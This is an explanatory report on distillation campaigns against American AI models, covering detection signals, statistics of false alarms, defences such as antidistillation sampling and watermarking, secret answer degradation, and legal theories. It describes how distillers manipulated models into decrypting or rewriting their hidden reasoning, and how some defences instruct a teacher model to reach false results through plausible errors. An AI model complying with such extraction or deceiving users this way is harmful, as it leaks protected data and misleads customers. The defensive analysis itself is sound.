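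This is good evidence that the Chinese military wants these companies' models, but not that it gained anything from Claude or GPT. The restriction on Z.AI came more than a year before the distillation that the agencies attribute to the company, and a DeepSeek model might sort documents for an army equally well without training on answers from American models. Cheung describes Chinese research on distillation for military use, which is more direct evidence, but research papers don't show that a system is in service. To support the accusation, the government would need to identify a military system and an ability it uses, and show that the developer got that ability from an American model.

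## How can American companies detect the campaigns?

The agencies first ask American AI companies to detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. A provider can rarely do this from a single prompt. In February, Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt in which distillers told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete, transparent reasoning. Many honest customers write similar prompts, and this one looked suspicious only because it was sent in tens of thousands of variations.

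### Signals in the traffic

In their summary, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for use out of proportion to the subscription, new accounts that go straight to their maximum, and "enterprise-scale throughput". According to SecureWorld, they also tell providers to compare timing and behaviour across pools of accounts, and they treat very large numbers of queries on one topic as a warning sign. The table also lists activity without idle hours and one account on many network addresses, both familiar signs of a shared or automated account.

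| Signal | Why a distiller produces it | Who else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Use far above what the subscription normally carries | Several people or programs share a flat-price plan, and unused allowance is wasted money | A programmer who keeps coding agents running all day |
| Maximum use from the first day | The operator expects a ban, so starting slowly only wastes time | A company that moves a finished product from another provider |
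| Business-scale throughput from a small account | Software sends the requests from a long list of tasks | A researcher running a benchmark |
| No idle hours | The list of tasks runs day and night | An app with customers in many time zones |
| One account on many network addresses | A reseller passes the account between users or through proxies | A frequent traveller |
| Several accounts acting in step | One program divides the work among them | A university class doing the same exercise |
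| Thousands to millions of requests on one topic | A training set needs many examples of the same skill | A shop sorting years of customer messages |

A distiller can hide most of these signals by having its software pause at night, start slowly and keep each account's use low, but each account then yields less. If Alibaba had kept every account to 50 exchanges a day, instead of the 850 or so it allegedly averaged at its peak, it would have needed 60,000 accounts for the same volume. So a signal can be worth watching even when distillers know about it.

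The links between accounts are harder to hide. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek's accounts showed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which it interpreted as software spreading requests across them. A distiller can use different payment cards and reword its prompts, but it still needs thousands of answers that exercise the same skill. If the accounts have nothing else in common, their focus on that skill may be the best remaining sign that they are linked.

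Some campaigns are hard to detect by volume. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 24 and 25 July, OpenAI observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one extraction pattern. That is an average of four prompts per user, far too few to set off a usage alarm. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. The company attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but has not published its evidence.

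These users all made the same strange request: they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, pasted it into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that they got the reasoning by manipulating the model, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. In September, Anthropic described Moonshot and DeepSeek doing much the same to Claude. They saved a "thinking signature", a code that stands for Claude's hidden reasoning, then got Claude to turn it back into text in a new session.

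An ordinary customer has hardly any reason to make this request, so it distinguishes distillers from other customers much better than heavy use does. But providers have to know about the trick to look for it.

### Limits on access

SecureWorld lists four kinds of MITRE ATLAS defence that the agencies recommend: rate limits, access controls, red-teaming and output obfuscation. Output obfuscation means changing what the model reveals, which overlaps with the agencies' request to alter answers.

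A distiller with 1,000 accounts can send a million requests a day without breaking a daily limit of 1,000 requests per account. The limit works better if the provider can tell which accounts belong together and cap their combined requests.

Access controls determine who gets an account and what it can do. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It checks identity only when an account shows signs of abuse, and bans accounts that fail. This spares most customers the inconvenience, but resellers can still get through by recruiting real people to pass the checks.

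Red-teaming, or attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, might have uncovered the decryption trick before distillers did. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw and strengthened its sign-up controls and network monitoring. In August, after OpenAI had stopped the July campaign, outside researchers told the company about a similar vulnerability, so banning the accounts had probably not removed the weakness.

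### Why a good detector can still be mostly wrong

Because few of a popular provider's customers are distillers, even a small rate of false alarms is a serious problem. Suppose 5,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts distil. These numbers and the detector's error rates below are invented.

The detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore finds 4,500 of the 5,000 distilling accounts, but it also flags 99,950 innocent ones. The probability that a flagged account really distils is

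4,500 / (4,500 + 99,950) ≈ 4.3%

or about one in 23. If an analyst needed ten minutes to check each flagged account, checking them all would take more than 17,000 hours, or almost nine years of full-time work. If the provider banned them without checking, it would lose about 22 innocent customers for every distiller.

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% leaves about 1,000 innocent accounts among 5,500 flagged ones, so about 82% of the flags are correct, even though the detector catches no more distillers than before. Once a detector catches most distillers, reducing its false alarms usually helps more than catching the last few.

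A provider can reduce false alarms by requiring two different signals before it flags an account. Suppose each signal catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts, and suppose their errors are independent. Both will flag 81% of the distillers, or 4,050, and 0.01% of the other accounts, or about 1,000. Compared with using one signal, the provider misses another 450 distillers but avoids nearly 99,000 false alarms.

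The multiplication assumes that the signals are independent, but they can share an innocent cause. A start-up that moves its product from another provider may reach its maximum use on the first day, run without idle hours and send every request in the same format. Seeing all three signals therefore adds less evidence than the multiplication suggests. A better second signal would be one with a different cause, such as a payment card that also paid for 40 other accounts.

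Academic work can be even harder to tell apart from a campaign. *SWE-smith* distilled Claude, so a detector that flagged its traffic as distillation would have been right. The provider would then have to decide whether to allow it, and that decision depends on who the researchers are and what they plan to do with the student model. SecureWorld also mentions large business customers and people running benchmarks as users whom a provider could misjudge.

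Grouping related accounts makes detection more manageable. If the 5,000 distilling accounts belong to ten pools, analysts can investigate ten groups instead of 100,000 separate accounts, and each group contains far more evidence than any one account. But a mistake about a group can affect every account in it. A university's students may share a network, a discount scheme and a homework assignment, and a provider that mistook them for one operation would ban them all.

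### What Anthropic's classifiers add

A classifier is a program that sorts requests into categories, such as ordinary use and attempted extraction. Anthropic says its classifiers are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations of its policies. In February, it said it also used "behavioral fingerprinting" to recognise patterns of distillation, but it did not explain which behaviours make up a fingerprint.

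The most detailed figures come from October, when the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) that Anthropic has a two-stage classifier with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. The classifier blocks attempts to make Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write its reasoning between particular tags, which is the method Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. It covers several of Anthropic's main commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

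In the invented example, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms against 4,500 correct ones, assuming the rate applies to accounts. If it applies to requests, a business that sends 1,000 harmless requests should expect about one wrongful block, and has a 63% chance of at least one if errors fall at random, so a provider could not reasonably ban a customer over a single block.

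Repeated blocks are stronger evidence than a single block, and Anthropic imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying. However, classifier errors are rarely random. A mathematics tutoring app might ask for numbered steps between tags in every request, and a classifier that misjudged one of these requests could misjudge hundreds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that legitimate customers can have their requests blocked and still pay for them.

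Distillers study the classifiers too. Anthropic says one laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Blocking a request therefore shows a distiller which technique to drop. The requests were also a warning sign for Anthropic, because few customers try thousands of ways to extract a model's hidden reasoning.

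Anthropic has removed some of the need to identify distillers by restricting how customers can use its models' reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation that contains reasoning by Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, Wallstreetcn reports. Older models cannot read newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning Sonnet 5.5 produced for it. That last rule should stop a distiller from carrying reasoning between unrelated accounts, even if Anthropic has detected neither. Anthropic can apply such rules without accusing anyone, although some honest developers have had to change their software to comply.

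### Have the new defences worked?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cites early evidence that its methods had reduced the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting.

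Detecting accounts quickly matters a great deal. At the average rate during the peak of Alibaba's campaign, an account would produce about 70 exchanges in two hours. If every account lasted only two hours, Alibaba would need about 42,000 new ones a day to keep up its volume. It could run each account faster, but that would make the accounts easier to spot.

The reduction is harder to judge than the speed, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If a distiller found a method the classifiers missed, Anthropic's count would fall while the distiller kept collecting data. The figure for reasoning tokens also leaves out finished answers, which are still useful for training.

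It also leaves out conversations that laboratories buy from resellers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) calls this route "elusive" and suggests that direct attacks may be simpler to stop. The requests come from ordinary users, so a provider would have to look for signs of resale instead of distillation.

The best outside support for Anthropic's claim is Moonshot's reported move to Google's and Meta's models. This suggests that the new defences affected at least Moonshot, but also that some of the distillation shifted to other companies' models.

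### Looking for traces in the student

A provider that does not detect the distillation requests can still examine the resulting model for evidence. The name that model outputs when asked to identify itself is weak evidence, as the dispute over Kimi K3 showed, and a careful distiller would remove it.

A statistical watermark would be harder to remove. At each step, the provider uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. Readers don't notice, but a student that trains on enough of the text may learn the same preference. In 100,000 tokens written by the student, chance alone would put about 50,000 in the favored half, with a standard deviation of about 158. A count of 51,000 would be more than six standard deviations too high. If each token were an independent choice, chance would produce a result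 like that less than once in a billion tests.

The preference could fade if the distiller rewrote the answers or mixed in text from several teachers. Tang and Yen's experiment gives some reason to think that such traces can survive filtering, since their student models picked up a teacher's attitude to risk largely from small differences in its wording. But even a clear watermark would show only that the student had trained on the provider's text, not who collected the text or how. The provider would also find it too late to stop the campaign, so a watermark is more useful as evidence than as a defence.

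### What one company cannot see

Third, the agencies ask model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see. The provider can read the prompts, but if they come through a cloud platform, the platform knows who is paying. An aggregator may know that the customer is sending the same prompts to three other providers. Each company might take the customer for an ordinary business until they combine this information and see a distiller collecting four answers to every question.

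A campaign is harder to detect when it is split between models from different companies. Anthropic says Z.AI, in a campaign to improve its hacking abilities, turned public data on software vulnerabilities into practice problems and had another American company's leading model solve them. Z.AI then allegedly used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. The other company would have seen someone solving security exercises, and Anthropic would have seen someone grading them. Teachers and researchers commonly do both, and only the combination looks like a system for producing training data.

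Companies already share some information. Anthropic said in February that it was sending other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities technical indicators, which could include network addresses and the wording of suspicious prompts. Johnson reports that OpenAI has told the Frontier Model Forum and others about the July campaign, and that OpenAI says other companies' models have the same vulnerability.

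Companies can share a distiller's technique much more easily than customers' names. If OpenAI explains how a distiller can make a model decrypt its own reasoning, Google can test Gemini for the flaw and fix it without learning anything about OpenAI's customers. Moonshot allegedly used nearly the same trick on Claude and GPT that summer, so whichever of Anthropic and OpenAI noticed first could have helped the other by warning it. Neither company has said publicly whether it did.

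The agencies did not say who should organise such sharing, and the most visible steps since the advisory have come from individual companies. OpenAI published an account of the July campaign on 30 September, and Anthropic described its defences on 12 October. Other providers can use information from both, but neither creates a standing arrangement for comparing suspicious accounts. OpenAI also withheld further details "for security reasons". A private channel would help companies share such details, since distillers can read public posts too.

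### Why companies hold back

One obstacle is lost revenue. According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic said publicly in October that its defences had cost it "meaningful" revenue, covering trillions of tokens. It pointed out that distillers are paying customers, so doing nothing is easier for a provider. Cloud platforms and aggregators that earn money on each request face the same incentive, and those without a frontier model of their own have less to protect. Anthropic urged them to build defences too, because otherwise distillers can move to the least protected service.

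Competition law is another obstacle to sharing, as the uncertainty in the spring showed. A list of a provider's heaviest customers, showing what they buy and pay, would help a rival's sales team, while a list of network addresses used by a fraud ring reveals little about the provider's business. The signals in the advisory include usage and subscription data, so a company that shared its raw records could easily give rivals more than they need for security.

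Prompts are especially difficult to share because they can contain private information. Anthropic found that the conversations Xiaomi allegedly replayed through Claude contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, who did not know their conversations had reached Anthropic. If Anthropic passed those prompts to OpenAI as evidence, it would expose the same people again.

Companies can compare payment card numbers or email addresses without exchanging the originals by using coded versions, which match only when the originals match. This works less well for prompts, because changing a single word produces a different code under ordinary coding methods. Distillers route traffic through home internet connections, so blocking a network address may also block an innocent household.

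In the invented example, even the better detector flags 1,000 innocent accounts. If each provider automatically banned customers on every other provider's list, a start-up among those 1,000 could lose access to all the leading American models in one day. It might well sue, and the company that first flagged it would have to defend a judgement based on statistical patterns.

Providers could limit the damage by sharing evidence and letting each company decide for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI are much less likely to be wrong about an operator if they suspect it independently and for different reasons than if OpenAI suspects it only because Anthropic does.

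## Should providers secretly give suspected distillers worse answers?

When a provider bans an account or refuses its requests, the distiller learns that it has been detected and can try another method. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore also want providers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers in order to "attenuate the payoffs" of the campaigns. This works only if the distiller doesn't notice, so that it keeps paying for the poor answers and uses computing power to train on them. If it noticed, it would throw the answers away and open new accounts.

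A provider could alter answers in several ways. For the earlier problem of finding the original price of a coat that costs $60 after a 20% discount, it could cut the reasoning to one line before the answer, $75. It could give a different correct solution that teaches a student model little about percentages, such as trying $70, finding the discounted price too low, and then trying $75. It could also change the style so that the student model picks up an irritating habit, or secretly pass the request to a weaker model. None of these requires a wrong answer, though some methods that researchers have tested do produce wrong answers.

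### Choosing tokens that teach badly

The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the software picks each token. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, start from the fact that a provider doesn't know which student the distiller will train. They use a small model of their own, called a proxy, as a stand-in. For each possible next token, they estimate whether training on it would make the proxy better or worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. The teacher then favours the harmful tokens, as long as it also considers them reasonably likely:

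score(token) = log p(token) / T + λ × Δ(token)

Here p is the teacher's probability, T is the temperature, and Δ is the estimated rise in the proxy's loss on the task after it trains on that token. The provider sets the strength of the defence with λ. The software converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way and picks a token.

Measuring Δ directly would mean training and testing the proxy once for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the answer. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a second copy of the proxy:

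1. Before answering any requests, they calculate which small change to the proxy's parameters would raise its loss on the task fastest.
2. They save a copy of the proxy with its parameters moved a small distance, ε, in that direction. This copy is slightly worse at the task.
3. At each position, they run both copies and compare the probabilities they give to each token:

Δ(token) ≈ [log p_worse(token) − log p_proxy(token)] / ε

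A token therefore counts as harmful if the worsened copy assigns it a higher probability than the original does. The shortcut works because, for small changes, training on a token raises the loss by as much as moving the model towards a higher loss raises that token's log-probability.

Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "but" 0.4, and λ × Δ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "but". At T = 1, the new probabilities are about 0.36 and 0.64. The teacher now usually writes "but", although "so" was originally more likely.

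In the main test, the teacher could still get 70% of problems right while training on its answers made the student worse at them than before distillation. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, had this effect only after the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%.

However, the altered text can be so strange that both honest customers and distillers would notice it. At about 71% accuracy, one answer to a question about a painter's sales began with the word "fiber" repeated and a claim that its main role was to provide "XML-RPC requests", but the solution that followed was correct.

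### What the distiller can recover

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested a milder setting on primary-school word problems. They also tried a cheaper defence, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a weak model:

p(token) ∝ p_teacher(token)^(1−γ) × p_weak(token)^γ

This makes the teacher less likely to produce text that the weak model would not have produced. A larger γ gives the weak model more influence.

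For each defence, they trained one student on all the answers equally and another that gave more weight to the answers that most improved its performance on a separate set of problems. The second student needed no extra access to the teacher.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student trained on all answers equally | Student that favours useful answers | Time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
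| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Mixing with a weak model | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the more selective student's score by about five points, but it lowered the score of the answers the provider's customers received by about as much. The extra time needed to generate answers would matter less if the provider used the defence only on suspects, but answers that suddenly took three times as long would give those suspects a clue that something had changed.

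Other distillers could clean up the text or ask again. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested both methods in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026). They started with defense settings at which the student lost about 40% of its accuracy and the teacher about 20%. A simple clean-up of the collected text recovered much of the student's loss. At weaker settings, asking twice as many questions as there were problems recovered almost all of it. They point out that honest customers would also need to ask again when an answer was wrong, so a provider can't easily limit distillers to one attempt per problem.

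The defence also works poorly if the distiller continues training the student with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After distillation, the students trained on altered answers performed worse than one trained on unaltered answers. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up with that student, and they did better than one that had skipped distillation. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, mainly because the teacher's performance had fallen so far.

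This fits how reinforcement learning works, since it needs a student that already solves a problem at least occasionally. Distillation from altered answers can still produce such a student, which reinforcement learning then improves. The researchers tested only mathematics, on small students with at most three billion parameters. But the accused companies can all run reinforcement learning, so a defence that fails after it is unlikely to be much use against them. Javaheri and colleagues also think that even a 10% loss in the teacher's performance would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

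### Rewriting, shortening and adding errors

Changing finished answers is simpler than changing how the model picks tokens. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine such defences, using one Qwen model as the teacher and a smaller one as the student. The distiller asked each of 10,000 questions once and did not try to clean the data.

| Change to the answers | Relative loss in the teacher's mathematics score | Student's mathematics score |
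|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8% |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 7.9% | 69.4% |
| 5% of answers deliberately wrong | 3.8% | 66.6% |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 23.5% | 66.6% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 13.0% | 64.4% |
| Reasoning removed | 83.9% | 31.4% |

Every defence lowered the mathematics score by a larger percentage for honest users than for the distiller's student model, and only removing the reasoning lowered the student's score severely. When nearly a third of the answers were wrong, the student could still learn from the other 70%. In programming, a skill four of the six companies allegedly wanted, no defence lowered the student's score by more than about 3%.

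The teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6% when Jiang removed the reasoning. This is hard to explain, because hiding the working doesn't make a correct answer wrong. The filter may have removed or damaged many of the answers too. If so, the result overstates both the harm to users and the protection against distillation.

Jiang also considers differential privacy, which adds enough noise to outputs to guarantee a limit on what they reveal, but judges that the noise would be "impractically large" for text from a language model.

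Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) report the best result for rewriting in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They had a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning to be hard to learn from but still correct and readable. They tested many versions of the rewriting instruction on proxy students and kept the most damaging one. The rewritten reasoning cut student accuracy by up to 61%, while the teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on easier problems and 22% on harder ones.

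The teacher improved because the model rewriting its output was much larger, with 120 billion parameters to the teacher's seven billion, and corrected the teacher's mistakes. A provider protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting, so its customers should not expect the same gain. Allouah and colleagues also found that such rewriting can make the reasoning much harder to read. When Ma and colleagues let the distiller paraphrase the rewritten text, the student did even worse, so paraphrasing did not remove the defence. But they didn't test reinforcement learning afterwards.

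Javaheri and colleagues also tested the reasoning summaries that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use. They had a weak model expand the summaries into approximate reasoning, then trained student models on the result. After reinforcement learning, those students did about as well as students trained on the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini. Summaries keep the exact reasoning private, but a student can apparently learn nearly as much from them.

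### Marking the answers

A provider can also mark its answers without making them worse. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues planted a made-up association between two terms in 10% of the teacher's answers, then asked students about the first term to see whether they would produce the second. With 20 questions, they detected the mark in 99 to 100% of trials with students that had trained on the marked answers, and wrongly detected it in at most 2% of trials with students that hadn't. Filtering and paraphrasing didn't remove the mark, and both lowered the student's accuracy.

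In the same test, the statistical watermark described earlier, which favours half of the possible tokens, lowered the teacher's accuracy from 89% to 71% and went undetected in two of the three students. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) reports a better trade-off between text quality and the strength of the mark in the student.

A watermark does little to reduce the value of the answers, so it doesn't achieve what the agencies want from altering them. But a provider can put one in everyone's answers without deciding who is a distiller. It does little harm to honest customers, although some will come across a planted statement that makes no sense.

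### How distillers can notice

The agencies say the Chinese companies check answers for "defensive countermeasures", but they don't explain how the checks work or whether any have caught a provider altering answers. A distiller needs to check answers anyway, because a model makes mistakes even when its provider hasn't altered the answers. In *SWE-smith*, for example, automatic tests rejected 64% of Claude's attempts at programming tasks.

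This makes the agencies' request hard to carry out. The distiller discards altered code that fails the tests, so the only changes that reach the student are to things the tests don't measure, such as the explanation and the style. Jiang's paraphrasing results suggest that a student loses little from such changes. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to solve this problem by altering only the steps that the rest of the reasoning most depends on, which is meant to make the change hard to spot.

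Wasting the distiller's money is a more modest aim. Suppose a provider secretly switched a suspect to a weaker model whose attempts passed the tests 18% of the time, half as often as Claude's did in *SWE-smith*. The distiller would need twice as many attempts to get the same number of good records. At *SWE-smith*'s limit of $2 per attempt, the maximum cost would rise from about $36,000 to about $72,000, which would hardly deter a company like Moonshot. The distiller would also see its success rate halve, and could conclude that the provider suspected the account.

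### What Anthropic tried in June

Anthropic tried secretly degrading answers three months before the agencies recommended it. Claude Fable 5, released in June, had hidden safeguards that weakened its answers to some requests about developing frontier AI. According to Noqta (2026), these requests included attempts at distillation, and the safeguards affected about 0.05% of tasks. Critics called the hidden safeguards "secret sabotage".

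Anthropic apologised within days. OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails* reports that the company promised to be more open about when the restrictions apply, even if that means Fable refuses more requests. The restrictions affected few tasks but still caused a backlash, perhaps because users couldn't tell whether their own tasks were affected.

Libon and colleagues describe another hidden measure, revealed when Claude Code's source code leaked. Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to some Claude Code sessions. A student model trained on records of those sessions might learn to call these tools. The leak also showed that Anthropic summarised the reasoning Claude writes between tool calls.

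Google disclosed an extraction attempt in February. It reports that it recognised the attempt in real time and protected Gemini's internal reasoning, but doesn't say whether it altered any answers.

### "Preserved thinking"

Anthropic has since relied more on rules that apply openly to all affected customers. Its *Preserved thinking* describes the main one. When a developer uses Claude through the API, the API returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The developer can't read the block but sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Distillers had found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that preceded the block.

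The API now checks that the earlier messages, the tools and the developer's standing instructions are the same as when Claude wrote the block. If they aren't, it returns an error. Developers can choose to have the API remove the block instead. Claude then answers without it, and the API reports which blocks it removed.

The rule covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only newer accounts on models such as Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it began with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among them.

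Alongside this rule, Anthropic limits the passing of reasoning between models and between accounts. The model limit matters because a less capable model with weaker safeguards might be easier to trick into revealing a stronger model's reasoning. The account limit, which covers Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 as well as Sonnet 5.5, makes it harder for a banned distiller to reuse its saved conversations in a new account.

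The rule also inconveniences honest developers. Many programs shorten old conversations to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through, and their developers may have to rewrite them. Removing thinking blocks can also make Claude write significantly more tokens, which customers pay for. But the developer sees an error or a notice and can fix the problem. The rule doesn't stop anyone from collecting summaries and finished answers, so it protects only the hidden reasoning.

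### The case against secrecy

Any detector flags some honest customers. A customer whose account is blocked can complain, but one who secretly gets worse answers may blame the model, or may not notice and use a bad answer. These customers have also paid for a model they didn't get, much like people who pay a dishonest reseller for Claude and get a cheap model instead.

The agencies would presumably reply that the changes are "targeted", since they recommend altering answers only for suspected malicious distillation. A provider could also make only changes that leave every answer correct. That would limit the harm to a wrongly suspected customer, but distillers recover most easily from those changes.

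Independent testing raises a similar problem, because running a benchmark can look like distillation. Even open restrictions caused trouble for people testing Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. If the switch were secret, testers would have no log to search, and a safety tester could conclude that a dangerous model was harmless.

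Providers could solve part of this by exempting safety researchers and outside evaluators, or by telling them when a restriction applies. But this helps only testers the provider knows about. Someone who buys an ordinary account to check whether the public gets the same model as the official evaluators can't ask for an exemption without spoiling the test.

Libon and colleagues add that a weak defence can be worse than none if companies and governments rely on it and stop looking for a better one. A provider can reduce this risk by testing its defence against distillers who clean their data, repeat their questions and continue training, and by publishing the results. It would not have to reveal which accounts it suspects.

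Some methods also require a model to mislead people. In Jiang's test, the teacher was instructed to solve the problem but reach a false result through plausible-looking errors. A provider that wants customers to trust its model has good reason not to train or instruct it to do this, even against cheats. Secretly sending the request to a weaker model is less troubling in this respect, because that model still tries to answer correctly and only the provider is deceiving the user.

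Defenders of secrecy can reasonably reply that a company using thousands of false identities has little right to complain about being deceived, but other people may be reading the answers. Transfer stations mix distillers' requests with those of students and programmers, and Moonshot allegedly used fraudulent accounts to forward its own customers' requests to Claude. If Anthropic had secretly given those accounts worse answers, Moonshot's customers would have received them, whereas blocking the accounts would have forced Moonshot to answer its customers some other way.

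## Is this kind of distillation illegal?

In their summary, the NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies gained "unauthorized access" to American models and so violated the providers' terms of use. They don't name a criminal law there. Others have used stronger words. CyberScoop wrote that the government was accusing the companies of trying to "illegally distill" American models, and Defense One used "steal" in its headline. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state, had already called Moonshot's alleged conduct a "heist".

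No American statute specifically forbids distillation. A court would have to apply laws on contracts, copyright, trade secrets, hacking and fraud, and the result would depend largely on how a company got the model's answers.

### Breach of contract

A provider suing for breach of contract must show that the distiller accepted its terms and broke one that a court will enforce. To win damages, it must also prove a loss. Acceptance is usually easy to prove. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) says that American courts generally enforce terms that a customer has to click to accept, but not terms that are only posted on a website. Anthropic makes people accept its terms when they create a Claude account.

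The ban on building competing models is more vulnerable to legal challenge. A company can usually refuse to deal with a rival altogether, but courts are warier when it deals only with customers who promise not to compete. Henderson and Lemley expect many such bans to fail for this reason.

Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that would create something like a copyright where Congress provided none. Anthropic made a similar argument as a defendant after the online forum Reddit sued it in June 2025 for allegedly scraping posts to train Claude. Anthropic said the claims were really about copyright and belonged in federal court. In March 2026, a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to a California court, Mondaq reports.

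Anthropic could now cite the ruling it lost to Reddit in a case against a distiller. The ruling would be of limited help because it decided only where Reddit's case should be heard, not whether Anthropic had broken Reddit's terms. Reddit's posts are also written by people, whereas Claude's answers probably have no copyright, which makes stronger the distiller's argument that copyright law preempts Anthropic's claim.

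The provider must then connect the breach to the company it is suing. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* lists what the provider would need to prove, including who acted, which account they used and what measurable harm they caused. If a reseller opened the account and accepted the terms, the provider would have to show that the reseller was acting for the distiller. A company that buys recorded conversations from a data vendor may never have accepted any terms covering them. Harm is also difficult to prove. Many distillers pay for their tokens, so the provider would have to estimate the sales it lost to the student model.

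### Copyright in the answers

Copyright protects works with a human author. Sokhansanj concludes that it doesn't cover a model's answers unless a person contributed enough to them, and that person is more likely to be the customer than the provider. Several providers also disclaim ownership of the answers or assign it to the customer in their terms.

Copyright probably protects the provider's software, but a distiller never receives it. It is less clear whether copyright also protects a model's parameters, and a distiller doesn't copy those either.

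Henderson and Lemley consider one way round this. A provider could train its model to memorise text the provider had written, then argue that the model is a compressed copy of a protected work. They doubt that any provider would argue this in court, because authors and artists use the same argument to claim that AI models are illegal copies of their work.

### Trade secrets and economic espionage

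A trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect and that is valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out. A closed model's parameters easily qualify. The model's ordinary answers don't fit the definition well, because the provider sells them to anyone with an account.

The provider must also show that the distiller used "improper means". Under federal law, reverse engineering (studying a product to learn how it works) is not improper. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) explains that trade secret law has never required reverse engineering to be difficult or expensive, and prohibits it only when it involves some other legal violation. The fake accounts could therefore matter here as well.

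The most useful precedent for providers is *Compulife v. Newman*, an appeals court decision from 2020. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes in four days from a public website. The court said no single quote was secret, but using a bot to take more than any person could collect might still be improper. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer, thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation, although no published decision has done so. Hrdy, in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, also thinks courts may treat distillation as misappropriation, especially where the terms of use forbid it.

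Sokhansanj disagrees, because *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code. The difference is important because the insurance quotes came from an existing database, and the bot copied a large part of it. Claude generates each answer on request, so a distiller who collects millions of them doesn't reconstruct a secret list.

Providers have a better case when distillers extract hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the analysis would change if distillers could obtain full, nonpublic chains of thought, but that there was no evidence of this. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both described operations in which distillers got models to decrypt hidden reasoning and write it out. If the recovered text is accurate, it is information that the providers encrypt and don't sell.

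A distiller could reply that the provider's model disclosed the secret. A similar question arose in February 2025, when OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, accused a competitor in a lawsuit of tricking its model into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its answers. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) describes the case as a test of whether extracting data from a model is lawful reverse engineering. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether such instructions can still be a trade secret if the model reveals them. OpenEvidence could answer that it had banned prompts meant to extract them, watched for such prompts and acted quickly when it found them. Sokhansanj mentions a jailbreaking case, apparently this one, that settled before a court could decide.

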